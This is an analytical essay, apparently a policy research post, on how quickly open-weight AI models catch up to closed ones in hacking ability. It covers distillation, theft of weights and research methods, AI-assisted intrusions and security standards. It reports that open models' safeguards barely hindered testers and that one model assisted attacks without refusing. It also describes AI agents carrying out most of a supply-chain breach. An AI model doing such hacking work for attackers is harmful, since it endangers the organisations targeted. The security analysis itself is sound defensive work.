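The difference in ability is larger than one might expect from a four-month lag. On average, it was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that this kind of lag is the time since a closed model first scored as high as the open one, and the best closed models have improved since then. On the index it uses, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4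 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

The lag of any single model is also uncertain. Epoch scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, but the plausible range runs from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag is almost twice as long on private tests, whose questions stay secret, as on public ones. If Epoch's figure understates the lag by as much, the true lag is nearer eight months. However, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their private questions, and faulty hosting could make the models look worse than they are.

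The best public measurements for hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it used only a few.

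AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests suggest that open models have not matched them quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the leading American models averaged 76 per cent and Kimi K3 averaged 32 per cent. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind on hacking, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

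For a small group that can wait, an open model is more convenient than a stolen one. AISI's testers found that the open models' safeguards hardly hindered them, and Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. Open models also cost less to use. AISI estimated that one long run of the network simulation cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. The group could rent an open model from a hosting company, but might need 28 chips to run a stolen one privately.

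Published models would fall further behind closed ones if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, which Beijing's draft export rules could encourage. Criminals who couldn't steal a closed model would then have to wait longer for a published one with the same capability.

### Training on another model's answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, which focused on complex reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate training method, and said it objected to how these companies had used it.

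The alleged campaigns then grew. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June to people affiliated with Alibaba. In September Anthropic put the figure for May to July at more than 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. The periods overlap, so some exchanges may appear in both counts. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. These are accusations by a competitor, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the latest one.

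A distiller can copy only what the developer's service returns. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's replies would contain few good examples of hacking. This is the outlet's inference, and neither institute tested it. Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking. If the inference is right, blocking dangerous answers stops individual misusers and also keeps the corresponding abilities out of models trained on the service's replies.

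Stealing the weights has no such limit. In the joint evaluation, the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, as a thief would use them, so the large gap on hacking roughly measures how much more hacking capability a thief would get than a distiller.

Distillation is mainly useful to companies that already have a strong model and the computing power to train it further. A criminal group benefits later, when one of those companies publishes the resulting model. Epoch's four-month average already reflects any distillation used to train the open models it scored, so distillation is no reason to expect a shorter wait.

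### Stealing the methods

A rival could also steal a developer's research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights". Some improve the main training run, some improve a model afterwards, and others make a finished model run more efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of improvements would help a rival nearly as much as tripling its computing power.

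A study that included a workshop with 20 specialists identified 44 ways to steal insights, many of which do not involve hacking. The workshop participants rated threats that involve people, such as recruiting an employee or getting one to talk, as highly feasible for every level of attacker, including amateurs.

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded computers, but insights are in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and many employees need them for their work. Outsiders can infer some insights from a released model's behaviour, and some are small enough to pass on in conversation. The participants' example was the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

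A developer with excellent protection for its weights could still lose much of its lead if someone steals its training methods. Stolen weights are useful immediately but go out of date, whereas a better training method can improve every model the thief makes afterwards. However, some insights are valuable for only weeks, because others discover them independently or find something better.

This route mostly helps large rivals. The exception is techniques for improving a finished model, which are often cheap enough for a small team to apply to an open model. A non-state group that learned such a technique might not have to wait the full four months.

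Protecting research insights against the best state hackers would be even more disruptive than protecting weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, it could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A developer may reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its research, but it should then expect a capable rival to catch up sooner than the security of the weights alone would suggest.

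### Thieves with AI tools

With enough help from AI, an excluded group might become able to steal the newest model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of how quickly AI models' hacking ability is growing. AISI measures this ability by the longest tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, where a task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

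Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state operations had over individuals. Its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a suspected Russian espionage group. Each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal broke into a software supplier and through it took data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An attacker could also reach a developer's weights through a supplier.

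In December 2026 American officials told the *New York Times* that hackers linked to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex to break into systems at several US agencies. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help defenders, and attackers adapted it, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says that an FBI alert about Artex in November did not connect the tool to these breaches or to China. China denies responsibility. The affected CIA system reportedly held no classified information.

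Artex is free to download, so criminals can use the same tool as a state. But it mostly tries known flaws that the victim has not fixed, and a developer at SL3 should have few of those. Keeping that number low may become harder. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for a web browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A company that installs every update on the day it arrives could still be attacked before then.

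RAND's grades give a rough idea of how much help a weaker attacker would need to match a stronger one. If "several weeks" means one month, "several months" four months and "several years" three years, an OC2 operation takes one person-month of work, OC3 takes 40, OC4 1,200 and OC5 36,000. Each grade therefore requires 30 to 40 times as much work as the one below. An AI tool that made every hacker ten times as productive would move an attacker about two-thirds of the way to the next grade on a logarithmic scale. It would not supply what only states have, such as trained spies and legal power over companies. AI seems more likely to bring skilled individuals close to the level of criminal syndicates than to bring syndicates up to the level of intelligence agencies.

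The developer's own models are better than those anyone can download. If AISI's trend continues, a model four to seven months ahead can handle hacking tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A developer could use its newest model to find flaws in its own systems before weaker attackers have a comparable one. AISI's simulations had no active defenders, so they probably overstate how well an attacker's AI would do against a developer that was watching for attacks.

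In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to give attackers with fewer resources more and more help. A developer would then have to keep improving its defences just to stop the same groups. Measures that stopped criminals in 2024, when RAND defined SL3, might not stop them in 2028.

### What four months is worth

If the lag stays at four months, an excluded party gets each new capability four months after the developer releases it. If AI made research three times as fast and the lag did not change, that party would be behind by as much progress as now takes a year.

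What defenders do during a delay determines whether it prevents harm or only postpones it. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar ones. As an example with invented figures, suppose that once excluded groups have a dangerous capability, there is a 2 per cent chance each month that one of them causes a catastrophe, until a defence makes the capability harmless. Work on the defence begins when the developer has the model. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period.

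| Time needed to build the defence | Groups steal the model at once | Groups get an equal model after 4 months | Groups get an equal model after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 11% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 22% | 15% | 4.0% |
| 10 years | 91% | 90% | 89% |

A four-month delay removes about two-thirds of the danger if the defence takes six months to prepare, and almost none if it takes ten years. The delay also helps little if defenders don't use it. If they started the six months of work only when the open model appeared, the chance of harm would be 11 per cent whether the delay had been four months or ten months.

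The delay is therefore most useful against dangers that people can deal with quickly. A software company that learns of a flaw from a closed model may be able to fix it within weeks, but its customers also have to install the fix. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of the open release of dangerous models observes that criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A four-month delay helps less against biological weapons, since vaccines and screening of suspicious orders may take years to put in place. Each later model brings another delay, but this helps little if the model that has already spread is dangerous enough.

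### Models nobody has released

The lags measured by Epoch and AISI run from the date on which a developer released its model. A thief who takes the model before release gains more. If the developer would have kept it private for *U* months and the lag is *L*, the thief gets the capability

*U* + *L*

months earlier than it would by waiting for an open equivalent. If *U* is three to nine months, as *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guessed, and the lag is four months, the theft would save the thief seven to 13 months. Nobody outside the company could shorten that wait by distillation, because an unreleased model has no customers.

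*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival that stole model weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for a released model when anybody can download something comparable within months. It is more plausible for an unreleased model that does AI research, since the thief can use it to catch up further. If developers start keeping their best research models for themselves, the lag between released models will become a worse measure of how far behind everyone else is.

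The objection that others will soon catch up anyway therefore applies most strongly to protecting a model that the public already uses. A developer with a limited security budget could spend it first on its unreleased models, which are also the ones a rival state most wants to steal.

### How soon stronger protection could be ready

Much of the dispute about partial protection assumes that the best state hackers will still be able to steal the weights. Lisa Thiergart's task force hopes to change that by 2028 or 2029. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the task force aims to keep unsafe models from malicious states and non-state groups, and to gain time for technical alignment work. More than 100 people have contributed, including security staff from the leading AI companies.

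The draft standard concentrates on developers approaching fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more and more of its models' value from using them itself rather than from serving customers. The draft covers the company's research and the models' outputs as well as the weights, so it also addresses theft of research methods and distillation by anyone who breaks in. It would not stop customers of a released model from distilling it.

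The first version of the standard deals with measures that take years, because a developer cannot add them in a hurry:

- **Buildings.** Developers would have to follow rules like those the American government uses for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The computers that process protected weights would be in shielded racks, so that nobody could reconstruct data from their radio emissions.
- **Chips.** AI chips should keep a model encrypted except inside the chip itself, even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally do not consider physical attacks. Developers have to ask for new features while the chipmaker is still designing the chip.
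- **Staff.** The draft proposes five levels of vetting and monitoring, and would require two people to approve critical operations. It is unclear whether private companies can investigate their employees thoroughly enough without government help.
- **Suppliers.** Companies would need approved manufacturers and ways to detect counterfeit or altered parts.

Some problems may remain even with an early start. Nobody can reliably find attacks hidden in the outside data developers train on. The task force also does not know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand the best state hackers.

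Developers are starting from roughly SL3 or just below it, although Anthropic says the latest estimate came from RAND researchers without access to its systems (quoted in Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). At the current lag between open and closed models, open models will match the closed models of December 2026 by the spring or summer of 2027. SL5 will therefore come too late to matter for those closed models, which can only have weaker protection.

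When new chip security features will be ready to protect the models of 2028 and later depends on decisions that developers make now. If a feature takes three years to develop, a company that asks for it in 2026 could have it in 2029. A company that waits until its model can automate AI research, perhaps in 2028, would have to guard that model without the feature until 2031.
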